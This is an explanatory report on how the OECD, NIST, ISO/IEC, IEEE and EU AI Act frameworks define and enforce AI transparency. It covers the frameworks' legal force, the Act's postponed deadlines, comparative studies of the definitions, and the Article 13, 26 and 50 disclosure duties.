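# How AI governance frameworks define transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability

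## The frameworks and the force each one has

AI governance frameworks set out how organisations should build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Governments, standards bodies and professional associations have published many of them since the late 2010s, and the ideas of transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability recur throughout.

Broadly, transparency means making information about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, available to someone. Explainability is the ability of a system, or the people who run it, to give people an account of how the system reached an output. A system or organisation is auditable when someone has the records, access and criteria to check it against stated requirements. Accountability means that one party must answer to another for its conduct and can face consequences. The frameworks agree on little beyond these broad definitions.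 For example, they differ over which information a firm must release and who may demand it.

The five main families of framework are the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the joint AI standards of the international bodies ISO and IEC, the European Union's AI Act, and industry standards such as those of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Their vocabulary overlaps heavily, but their force differs greatly. A company can be fined millions of euros for violating the AI Act but faces no penalty for ignoring the OECD's principles.

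### Who wrote each framework, and what ignoring it costs

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its five principles in 2019 and last revised them in 2024. Transparency and explainability share the third principle, and accountability is the fifth. The AI Journal's *Global AI Governance*, a guide by lawyers at the firm Bradley, describes the principles as non-binding but influential. The OECD expects member countries to support them actively and make their best efforts to implement them, but a government that does nothing faces no penalty. The principles are influential because the G20 has adopted them and the drafters of both the NIST framework and the AI Act drew on them.

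NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, released its framework on 26 January 2023. Congress had ordered the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, drafting took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. The framework is meant for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework calls it voluntary, and nobody certifies compliance with it. Legislators can still attach consequences to it. According to The AI Journal, Colorado's AI Act, as it stood in August 2025, required firms using high-risk systems to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework or a comparable one.

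The IEEE is a professional association of engineers. Its standard IEEE 7000, published in 2021, is for people who design software-based systems, with or without AI. Engineers identify the values of the people with a stake in a system, turn these into requirements, and use a "Value Register" to record how the values connect to design features. The standard doesn't prescribe the values. It is voluntary, and the IEEE did not design it for formal certification. A team that doesn't use it gives up a method for doing this work and perhaps some evidence of care that it could show later.

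ISO/IEC 42001 carries more weight because an organisation can pass or fail it. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023 for any organisation that uses AI in its products or services. It is a management-system standard, so its requirements cover how an organisation runs its processes, not how a given product performs. Seven of its ten clauses are mandatory for certification, and they cover areas from leadership and planning to performance evaluation and improvement. Adoption is voluntary. An organisation that fails the audit doesn't get a certificate and may lose customers who require one, but no regulator intervenes. Related standards supply vocabulary, and NIST based its description of an AI system partly on one of them, ISO/IEC 22989.

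The EU AI Act is the only one of the five that is law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It also applies to companies outside the Union if they sell AI systems there or if people in the Union use the output. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the current statute, sets out three tiers of maximum fine. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The higher figure in each tier applies, except for small and medium-sized enterprises, which face the lower one. For the same breach in the middle tier, a start-up with €10 million in turnover could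 be fined up to €300,000, and a multinational with €10 billion up to €300 million.

### What a definition does in each kind of document

Because the frameworks differ in force, their definitions serve different purposes. In a principle, a definition guides judgement, so loose wording is not a serious defect. For example, two officials drafting a procurement policy can cite the OECD's wording on transparency in support of different clauses, and argue until somebody decides.

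In a voluntary framework, a definition gives people in an organisation a common vocabulary, and the organisation chooses how fully to apply the framework. NIST expects organisations to put its framework into practice "in varying degrees and capacities", so two firms can adopt the same definition of a trustworthy system and do very different amounts of work.

A certifiable standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 leaves less room for interpretation, because an auditor has to reach a finding. The auditor needs evidence such as a written policy, a named owner or a dated record, and the standard's definitions matter chiefly because they affect what evidence the auditor requests. This makes compliance easier to check, but it also shifts the meaning of terms such as "transparency" towards what an organization can document.

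In a statute, definitions decide whom the law covers and who can be fined. NIST defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that, given certain objectives, can produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs. The AI Act's definition is similar but adds the condition that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A bank might have an old scoring program built from rules its staff wrote by hand. It matters little whether the program fits NIST's definition, because the bank can choose whether to apply the framework. But the Act covers the program only if it infers, in which case the bank may face the full set of duties for credit scoring. The Commission, the EU's executive, has issued guidelines on the Act's definition to help firms work out whether the law covers them.

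The non-binding frameworks also use broad terms for the people and organisations involved. The OECD defines "AI actors" as "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", and NIST adopted the term. It covers a model developer, a hospital running a diagnostic tool and arguably a consultant who tests that tool. This breadth does no harm because neither framework imposes fines. The AI Act has to divide these actors into separate roles because its Article 99 ties fines to the obligations of each role.

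On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports and other nonstatutory documents. The lawyer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term currently covers the same technologies and existing legal definitions stand. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), carried its new title by 30 September but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. The order also gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose statutory language, but the term would change in law only if Congress enacted that language.

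### Roles and risk categories in the AI Act

The Act's two most important roles are provider and deployer. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that commissions a recruitment tool from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is the provider, and the employer that buys the tool is a deployer. An employer that builds the tool for its own use is both. An affected person is someone about whom others use the system's output, such as the job applicant, who may never see the system.

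The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the duties depend on the level. The top level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Minimal-risk systems, at the bottom, have almost no duties under the Act. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, which are one level up, the Act mainly requires disclosure.

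Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems, the second level from the top. A system can fall into this category under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration. Examples are software that filters job applications and software that scores creditworthiness. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by those laws, such as a medical device or a lift, can also be high-risk.

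The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. It can request documents, obtain access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities mainly enforce the rules for most other systems.

### What applies in December 2026

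The Act's duties take effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed several of them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states being slow to set up national authorities.

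| Duties under the AI Act | Apply from | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices; rules on AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Apply |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Apply; models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Apply |
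| Machine-readable marking of output, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

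The newest changes to the AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act's ninth prohibition, a ban on nudification apps, began to apply (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), and the grace period for marking AI-generated output ended. Fines can reach 7% of turnover for breaking the ban and 3% for failing to mark output (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The general transparency duties of Article 50 kept their original date, which COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses because coverage of the delay could easily lead firms to think these duties were delayed too.

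Most of the Act's provisions on the four concepts are in the postponed part, which contains the requirements for high-risk systems and the matching obligations of providers and deployers, including those on documentation and human oversight. Companies therefore do not yet have to comply with much of what the Act requires on explanation and audit. Some systems may never have to, because a high-risk system already on the market when the new dates arrive comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a recruitment tool that a vendor launches in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns could stay exempt indefinitely, unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case the deadline is 2 August 2030.

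Whether the new dates will hold is harder to judge. The Commission had wanted to start the high-risk duties only once it had confirmed that harmonised standards were ready. These are European standards, written at the Commission's request, that give technical detail to an EU law, and a product that meets them can be legally presumed to meet the law. Parliament and Council rejected the Commission's plan and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies now have a fixed deadline but no assurance that the standards will be ready before it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the reform as more cosmetic than real and thinks that Brussels mainly gained time. That seems largely right for the high-risk duties, although the legislators did change some definitions. For instance, they specified that a component has a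 safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, which directly affects which products count as high-risk.

NIST is also revising its framework. The main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, carries the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" but gives no date for the new text. The revision is partly a response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of the four concepts is on that list, so their definitions may well survive, but the instruction could affect neighbouring passages on fairness. Meanwhile, NIST has kept adding to the framework, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure. For now, organisations still use version 1.0, from January 2023.

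### Four questions for every definition

Documents this different need a common set of questions before anyone can compare their definitions.

1. What must a party disclose or answer for? It may be the existence of an AI system, the way the system works, a single decision or the conduct of the whole organisation.
2. To whom? When the Commission requests a model's documentation from its provider, the information goes to a regulator, and a person whom the model has harmed may learn nothing from it.
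3. When? A duty can arise before a product goes on sale, at the moment someone uses it, after an incident, or only when somebody asks.
4. On what evidence? A firm may be able to rely on its own statement, or it may have to produce records, test results or access to the system so that an outsider can find out whether the statement is true.

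## What each framework means by transparency

Transparency was the most common principle in the 84 AI ethics documents that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined in *Artificial Intelligence*, appearing in 73 of them. The documents differed widely on what developers should disclose, which could include source code, a system's limits, the evidence for using it or the money invested in AI. Brännström and Xanthopoulou (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, still describe transparency in AI-supported decision systems as "widely required but poorly defined".

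### The definitions

The OECD's Principle 1.3 asks AI actors to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". People should gain a general understanding of AI systems, including what they can and can't do, and should know when they are dealing with one, including at work. People affected by an output should be able to understand it, and people harmed by it should be able to challenge it. AI actors need to explain the data and logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful", a condition that doesn't apply to the principle's other aims.

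NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework, defines transparency in section 3.4 as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to "individuals interacting with such a system", whether or not they know they are doing so. The information ranges from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system and when. NIST adds that the level of information should suit people's role or knowledge and the stage of the system's life.

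ISO/IEC defines transparency in ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard from 2022. According to Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*, the standard treats transparency as a property that a system has when "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) adopts this definition and separates it from organisational transparency, which concerns how an organisation communicates its activities and decisions. For example, a company could document a chatbot thoroughly without telling anyone why it launched the product after poor test results. ISO/IEC 12792 deals mainly with the documentation of the system and covers the organisation only where its processes affect the system.

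ISO/IEC 12792 also words the definition in two ways, though it cites the same paragraph of ISO/IEC 22989 for both. In the introduction, stakeholders "receive relevant information", while in clause 5.4 "appropriate information" is made available to them. The difference could matter because a company that posts a technical document on its website has made information available, but the people concerned may never receive it.

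The AI Act does not define transparency in Article 3, its list of definitions. The closest it comes is Recital 27, a paragraph of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but imposes no duties. The recital draws on 2019 ethics guidelines from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Under the recital, transparency includes "appropriate traceability and explainability". Traceability means keeping records that link an output to the data, model version and decisions behind it. Transparency also includes making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of the system's capabilities and limitations, and informing affected persons about their rights.

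The IEEE has a separate transparency standard, IEEE 7001, in the same series as IEEE 7000. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain that its drafters wanted assessors to be able to measure and test transparency. The standard therefore sets numbered levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The final text, Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022), *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, is numbered 7001-2021 because the IEEE accepted it in December 2021, three months before publication.

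| | What must a party disclose? | To whom? | When? | On what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principle 1.3 | Capabilities and limits, the use of AI, and the basis of an output where feasible | Stakeholders, including workers and people whom an output affects | During an interaction and after an output; otherwise open | None specified |
| NIST section 3.4 | The system and its outputs, from design to deployment | Individuals interacting with the system, and AI actors | Throughout the system's life, including when someone detects harm | None required; NIST suggests keeping records of where training data came from |
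| ISO/IEC 22989 and 12792 | "Appropriate" information about the system and, to a lesser degree, the organisation | "Relevant" stakeholders | The organisation decides | Documentation, with contents that the organisation selects |
| AI Act, Recital 27 | Records and explanations, the use of AI, capabilities and limits, and rights | People dealing with the system, deployers and affected persons | During development and use | None in the recital; the Act's articles set requirements for some systems |
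| IEEE 7001 | Depends on the group and level | Five named groups | Before, during or after use, depending on the level | An assessment against a numbered level |

### Who receives the information

The definitions differ most over people who never use a system but are affected by it. Suppose a landlord buys a program that scores prospective tenants from court and credit records, and turns down an applicant after it gives her a low score.

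The OECD's principle clearly covers this applicant, who should be able to understand the output, where feasible, and challenge it. NIST's definition fits her badly because it concerns people who interact with the system, and only the landlord does. The definition includes people who don't know they are interacting with AI, which would help her if she had typed her details into an online form connected to the program, but the program took its data from elsewhere. However, NIST also considers transparency "often necessary" for redress when an output is wrong, and that purpose covers her better than the definition does.

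Under ISO/IEC 22989, the applicant is a stakeholder because the term includes anyone who can be affected by a decision or believes they are. But the standard's definition of transparency covers only information given to "relevant" stakeholders. The software company would probably decide whether she is relevant, and it might reasonably think first of its customer, the landlord.

Under Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, deployers, such as a landlord who screens tenants with an AI system, should be told what the system can and can't do. Affected persons, such as the rental applicants, should be told only what rights they have. The closest group in IEEE 7001 is the general public and bystanders, which fits a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot better than an applicant who gets a low score.

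A company could therefore truthfully claim to be transparent under NIST's definition while this applicant learns nothing. Any enforceable right she has to more information depends on other laws and on two articles of the AI Act that apply to certain high-risk systems. Article 26 covers telling people when such a system is used in decisions about them, and Article 86 covers explaining those decisions.

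### Whether transparency includes explanation

NIST treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support each other. In its summary, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. ISO/IEC 22989 also defines explainability separately from transparency. The OECD puts transparency and explainability under one principle, and Recital 27 of the EU AI Act makes explainability part of transparency.

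This changes how a company would judge its own system. A bank might use a neural network to block suspicious payments. It might publish the sources of the training data, the error rates and the names of the managers who approved the system, even though nobody at the bank can explain why the network blocked a particular payment. Under NIST's framework, the bank could report good transparency but poor explainability, whereas under Recital 27 the missing explanation is a failure of transparency. A European customer who reads "transparent" in the bank's NIST-based report could easily expect an explanation that the bank did not mean to promise.

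Papers that apply the Act tend to use the recital's broad sense of transparency. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025), which is about hand-gesture recognition software, equates transparency under the Act with appropriate traceability and explainability. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also includes telling people that they are using AI and presenting outputs in accessible language.

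Two later frameworks describe NIST's narrower sense of transparency inaccurately. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) describes it as emphasising interpretability, which NIST lists separately. *SCITUS* (2026), an adaptation of NIST's framework for Canada, gives a "NIST definition" that combines "openness about system operations, capabilities, and limitations" with a clear assignment of responsibility. Section 3.4 of NIST's framework contains no such definition. The SCITUS definition is reasonable guidance, but it leaves out who should have access to the information, so a reader who relied on it wouldn't notice how NIST limits the audience.

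### How ISO/IEC 12792 fills in the word "appropriate"

The OECD, NIST, ISO/IEC and Recital 27 all use the word "appropriate" in describing transparency. ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, is the most detailed attempt to list what appropriate information might include. The European standards body CEN adopted it without changes, and its member countries had until May 2026 to make it a national standard. CEN's adoption doesn't by itself make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

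The standard is a taxonomy, which here means an organised list of items that an organisation can document. It has four levels:

- Context covers the system's surroundings, including labour practices, consumer needs and environmental effects.
- System covers the product as a whole, such as its intended purposes, its limitations, the uses that its maker recommends or rules out, and its measured performance.
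- Model covers the internal workings, including the algorithm, the settings used in training, and the computing hardware and costs.
- Dataset covers where the data came from, how people prepared it, its biases and who maintains it.

Datasets have their own level because developers often reuse the same data in several systems. The documentation is modular for a similar reason. In the standard's example, a developer releases a general-purpose model as open source and documents how it works internally and which uses are recommended or ruled out. Another company that builds a product on the model writes new system-level documentation, refers to the developer's documentation for the model, and adds a section on any custom model of its own.

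The second company may leave out the developer's lists of recommended and precluded uses if it considers them irrelevant to its product. For example, a product that only sorts photographs doesn't need a warning about translating legal contracts. But the company selling the product decides what is irrelevant, and a careless company could drop a warning that its customers needed.

Clause 5.3 gives organisations further discretion. Some items don't apply to every system. For example, variety of language is irrelevant to a dataset of images. Others may be inappropriate to disclose. The standard's examples include proprietary source code, the funders of a dataset when a contract forbids naming them, and the pay of data labellers, where disclosure could raise privacy concerns. An organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits of each item to "define the appropriate level of transparency needed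 for its specific use case".

Such a clause is reasonable because nobody could usefully publish every item on the list, and some disclosures would harm people. Under the standard, organisations should consider whether an item could do more harm than good to individuals and societies. But this is only one example of what to weigh, and "costs" aren't limited to harm of that kind. A company could also count embarrassment or lost sales, and it makes the judgement itself even though it has the most to lose from disclosure. NIST allows similar discretion, since it wants transparency measures to take account of an organisation's resources and its need to protect proprietary information.

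As a result, a supplier's claim to follow ISO/IEC 12792 is better evidence of how it organises its documentation than of how much it discloses. Two suppliers could apply the standard to almost identical products, and one might publish the known biases in its training data while the other withholds them. It would help customers to ask which items a supplier left out and why.

Documents that companies already produced influenced the standard's design. In the original proposal, on the website of the British standards body BSI, the drafters compared their planned forms to Google's Model Cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes. The published standard has an annex with examples of such templates.

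AI Standards Hub's *Towards transparent and explainable AI*, the output of a workshop meant to inform the ISO/IEC standards, proposed a stricter definition, under which stakeholders should have "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information". Participants considered "truthful" but preferred "faithful". Serwano, in *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, a BSI blog post, reports that the draft was one of two at the centre of a workshop run by the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative. The published standard nevertheless kept "appropriate". Either "faithful" or "truthful" would have made accuracy part of the definition, and "comprehensive" would have made selective disclosure harder to defend.

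### How IEEE 7001 measures transparency

IEEE 7001 leaves less to an organisation's judgement, because its levels describe what each group should get. Lund, Orhan and colleagues (2025) summarise these levels as a single scale in *Standards, frameworks, and legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) transparency*. Level 1 calls for basic material such as a user manual, and level 2 for interactive material or descriptions that non-experts can follow. At level 3, the system gives explanations in real time and experts can see its logs. Levels 4 and 5 require detailed and continuous information about the system's behaviour and decisions.

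Winfield and colleagues describe separate levels of transparency for each of the standard's five groups, so one system can score well for one group and badly for another, a difference that a single score would hide. For example, a care robot might explain its actions to its user on request but keep no record that an accident investigator could read.

The levels in IEEE 7001 can serve as a specification or as a test. A hospital could state the levels it wants for patients and for investigators before it buys a robot, and an assessor could later check whether the robot reaches them. IEEE 7001 is the only text in the table with written criteria that two assessors could use to settle a disagreement about a system's transparency. However, the standard is about autonomous systems, and its categories work less well for software that only produces a score.

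### Whether the definitions agree

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven documents from 2019 to 2024: the AI Act, the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, ISO/IEC 22989, IEEE 7000, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, a specification from the German engineering association VDE, and a guideline from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The OECD document is a tool based on the AI Principles, not the principles themselves. The study doesn't cover NIST's framework or IEEE 7001.

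The seven authors checked each document against 24 criteria. One was whether the document defines transparency or a closely related concept. Three covered the stages of a system's life, eleven covered the information and its limits, and nine covered the audience. The authors scored each criterion yes, no or unclear. A yes meant that the document "distinctly" adopted the idea, either explicitly or by clear implication. At least two authors read each document. If they disagreed, a group of at least five authors decided, and if that group couldn't agree fully, the score was "unclear".

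All seven documents discuss transparency, treat it as dependent on the audience, and cover code, models and training data. Six link transparency to explaining particular outputs. The exception is IEEE 7000, the only one not written specifically for AI. The authors found the definition of transparency unclear or missing in the OECD, VDE and Fraunhofer documents. Only ISO/IEC 22989 explicitly covers the end of a system's life, and the authors found no concrete measures for that stage. ISO/IEC 22989 also doesn't require telling users that they are dealing with AI. IEEE 7000 is unclear on this point, and the other five require it.

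The differences over audience were larger:

| Audience | Documents that clearly include it |
|---|---|
| End users | All seven |
| Affected people who don't use the system | All except ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Developers | All except the OECD framework and, less clearly, the Expert Group's guidelines |
| Testing and auditing organisations | Four of the seven |
| Regulators and public authorities | The AI Act and the VDE specification |

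Most of the documents therefore focus more on informing users than on informing anyone who could check the information. A user can read that a medical system is 95% accurate but usually can't test it. An auditor or regulator might be able to, but five of the seven documents don't clearly identify regulators as an audience. The AI Act was also the only document to discuss the obligations that the maker of a general-purpose model has to a company that builds on it. The authors think this is partly because most of the other documents date from before 2023.

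Overall, the study found that no two documents "share a completely compatible conception" of transparency. It attributes this partly to the documents' different purposes and partly to a habit of listing measures without first defining transparency. The study describes itself as a pilot and acknowledges that seven documents are a small sample and that the scoring required interpretation. The selection leans heavily towards Germany and the EU.

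In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) reached a milder conclusion. They read ten national policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and marked passages on any of 19 themes. They also collected 322,209 AI research papers that used at least one word from a list based on NIST's framework. For each of 13 terms, they read the 50 most-cited papers in 2021, 650 in all, and compared each paper's usage with NIST's definition.

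The researchers found that definitions "differ but not excessively". All five countries wanted people to know when they were interacting with a system that uses AI to make decisions, although Canada made an exception for systems whose effects are brief and reversible. Most of the papers that mentioned transparency used the word in NIST's sense, often alongside explainability or interpretability. Some governments did not separate transparency from explainability, which the researchers called confusing.

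The choice of documents explains part of the contrast. Toney-Wails and colleagues chose countries closely allied with the United States that all adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Their ten documents are all national government texts, mostly guidance, and include nothing from the EU, ISO or the IEEE. Such documents are likely to resemble each other. Genovesi and colleagues compared a statute, a vocabulary list and a manual for engineers, which would differ even if their drafters had the same idea of transparency.

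The two studies also use very different standards. If "completely compatible" means giving the same answer on every criterion, even quite similar documents can fail, because one difference in 24 is enough. If any two documents had a 90% chance of agreeing on each criterion, independently of the others, they would have only about an 8% chance (0.9 to the power of 24) of agreeing on all 24. "Not excessively" has no threshold. Toney-Wails and colleagues also selected papers because they contained particular words, then compared them with a NIST definition broad enough to fit many uses of "transparency".

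Both findings can be right, because governments largely agree that people should know when AI is involved in a decision, but the frameworks differ on what else to disclose and to whom. The more detailed comparison by Genovesi and colleagues is more useful to a company writing a disclosure, which needs to know what facts to include and who will read them. Most of the differences arise because one document covers something that another omits. A company can therefore often satisfy several frameworks by following the most demanding one on each point, at least until disclosure conflicts with privacy or trade secrets.

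More recent comparisons divide in a similar way. Lund and colleagues compared standards, frameworks and legislation from several countries and emphasised shared features such as risk-based levels of transparency, documentation that developers keep up to date, and explanations adapted to different groups. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) tries to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act in a single taxonomy. It also notes that NIST's framework lost some of its legal support in 2026, when Colorado repealed and replaced its original AI Act.

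Brännström and Xanthopoulou define transparency as a relation between a system and a person. A system is transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can be used to answer their legitimate questions. They disagree with the usual approach, taken by ISO/IEC, of treating transparency as a property of the system. They argue that this produces assessments that don't carry over from one organisation to another. To assess transparency, they use interviews and participatory design to map how information flows between the provider's AI system and the deployer's decision process. They then check whether the map has enough information to answer a given question.

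This could be an improvement for people like the rejected tenant, who wants to know which record lowered her score. The software company may have documented its model in full, but if the program gives the landlord only a number, neither she nor the landlord can find out. A review of the model alone could miss this problem, while a map of the whole process would reveal it. The proposal still depends on someone deciding which questions are "legitimate", and a company could interpret that word as narrowly as it interprets "appropriate".

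## Transparency duties for AI systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes several transparency duties. Article 13 requires a company that sells a high-risk system to give its business customers enough information to use it properly. Article 26 requires those customers to tell workers, and many of the people they make decisions about, that the system is in use. Article 50 covers chatbots, generated images and some other AI, whether or not it is high-risk, and mostly requires companies to disclose that AI is involved. Developers of general-purpose models have further duties under Article 53.

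| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13: interpretable design and instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Before the system goes on the market or into service | None in the article |
| Article 26(7): notice of a high-risk system at work | Employer that deploys it | Affected workers and their representatives | Before use | None in the paragraph |
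| Article 26(11): notice of a system's role in decisions | Deployer of an Annex III system | People subject to the decisions | No time stated | Separate rules for law enforcement |
| Article 50(1): notice of interaction with AI | Provider | People interacting with the system | By the first interaction | Obvious cases; some criminal investigations |
| Article 50(2): machine-readable marking | Provider of a generative system | Anyone who may encounter the output | When someone checks the content | Standard editing; minor alterations; some criminal investigations |
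| Article 50(3): notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | People exposed to the system | By the first exposure | Some criminal investigations |
| Article 50(4): labels on deepfakes | Deployer | The audience | By the first exposure | Some criminal investigations; lighter rules for art and satire |
| Article 50(4): labels on texts about matters of public interest | Deployer | Readers | By the first exposure | Some criminal investigations; texts with human review and editorial responsibility |

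Of the duties in the table, only those in Article 50 apply so far, because the EU postponed the rest.

### What providers must tell deployers

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers, but thorough instructions don't make up for a system whose output deployers can't interpret.

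The instructions must contain at least:

- the name and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative
- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect on the basis of testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
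- where applicable, the system's technical capacity to help explain its output, and information that helps deployers interpret it
- when appropriate, how well the system performs for the particular people or groups it is meant for
- when appropriate, specifications for input data and relevant information about the training, validation and testing data
- any changes to the system that the provider had already planned when it first assessed the system's conformity with the Act
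- the measures for human oversight
- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

The Act is stricter here than ISO/IEC 12792, which lets an organisation weigh costs and benefits before it discloses an item. A provider that knows its system becomes less accurate in poor light must tell deployers, even if this costs it sales. However, the items on explaining output, on performance for particular groups and on training data apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", and the provider is the first to judge whether they apply. A deployer worried about discrimination would probably need those items.

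### What deployers must tell workers and people subject to decisions

Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. For example, a warehouse operator that plans to allocate tasks with software that analyses workers' behaviour would have to tell them beforehand. The article does not require workers' consent, though national employment law may give them more of a say.

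Article 26(11) also applies outside the workplace. Deployers that use a system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The duty doesn't cover products that are high-risk only under Annex I. For example, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must inform them, but Article 26(11) doesn't require a hospital to tell patients that an AI medical device reads their scans.

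The notice required by Article 26(11) can be very short. Under Recital 93, it should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the person's right to an explanation under Article 86. But the recital isn't binding, so a bank that wrote only "we use a high-risk AI system to assess your application" would arguably comply, and many applicants would never learn that they could ask for an explanation.

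### The Commission's guidelines on Article 50

Most of the detail on Article 50 comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties began to apply, but its covering communication (European Commission, 2026) postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, includes the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

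The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they are meant to help national authorities enforce Article 50 uniformly, so a company that departs from them should expect to defend its own interpretation.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact directly with people. It doesn't apply when a helpdesk worker uses AI to help write replies, because the customer is dealing with the worker. In its guidelines, the European Commission warns companies against exploiting this by merely giving staff the chance to intervene. Staff must properly review the AI's messages and send them themselves, although the guidelines don't specify how careful the review must be.

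Providers don't have to tell people that they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission bases its interpretation of this test on the "average consumer" in EU consumer law. A provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and how informed and attentive an average member of that audience would be. It then considers whether that person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI. General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough, and a human profile picture or a natural-sounding voice makes the exception less likely to apply.

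A code-review assistant available only to professional developers passes this test, and so does a diagnostic system that only trained health professionals use. A lifelike robotic pet fails it, as does a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers might think a person wrote.

The Commission is stricter about systems that the general public can use. If the users may include children, older people or people with disabilities, for whom the use of AI is less obvious, the provider can't rely on the exception. This protects the people most likely to be fooled, but it fits awkwardly with the Act's wording, which refers to a reasonably well-informed person. A provider could plausibly challenge the Commission's interpretation in court, but most will probably find it cheaper to add a one-line notice.

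When notice is necessary, the European Commission considers the following insufficient on their own:

- a disclosure that appears only in terms and conditions, a URL or documentation
- a watermark or metadata that users can't perceive
- an ambiguous term such as "assistant", or a human-like figure that could mislead users
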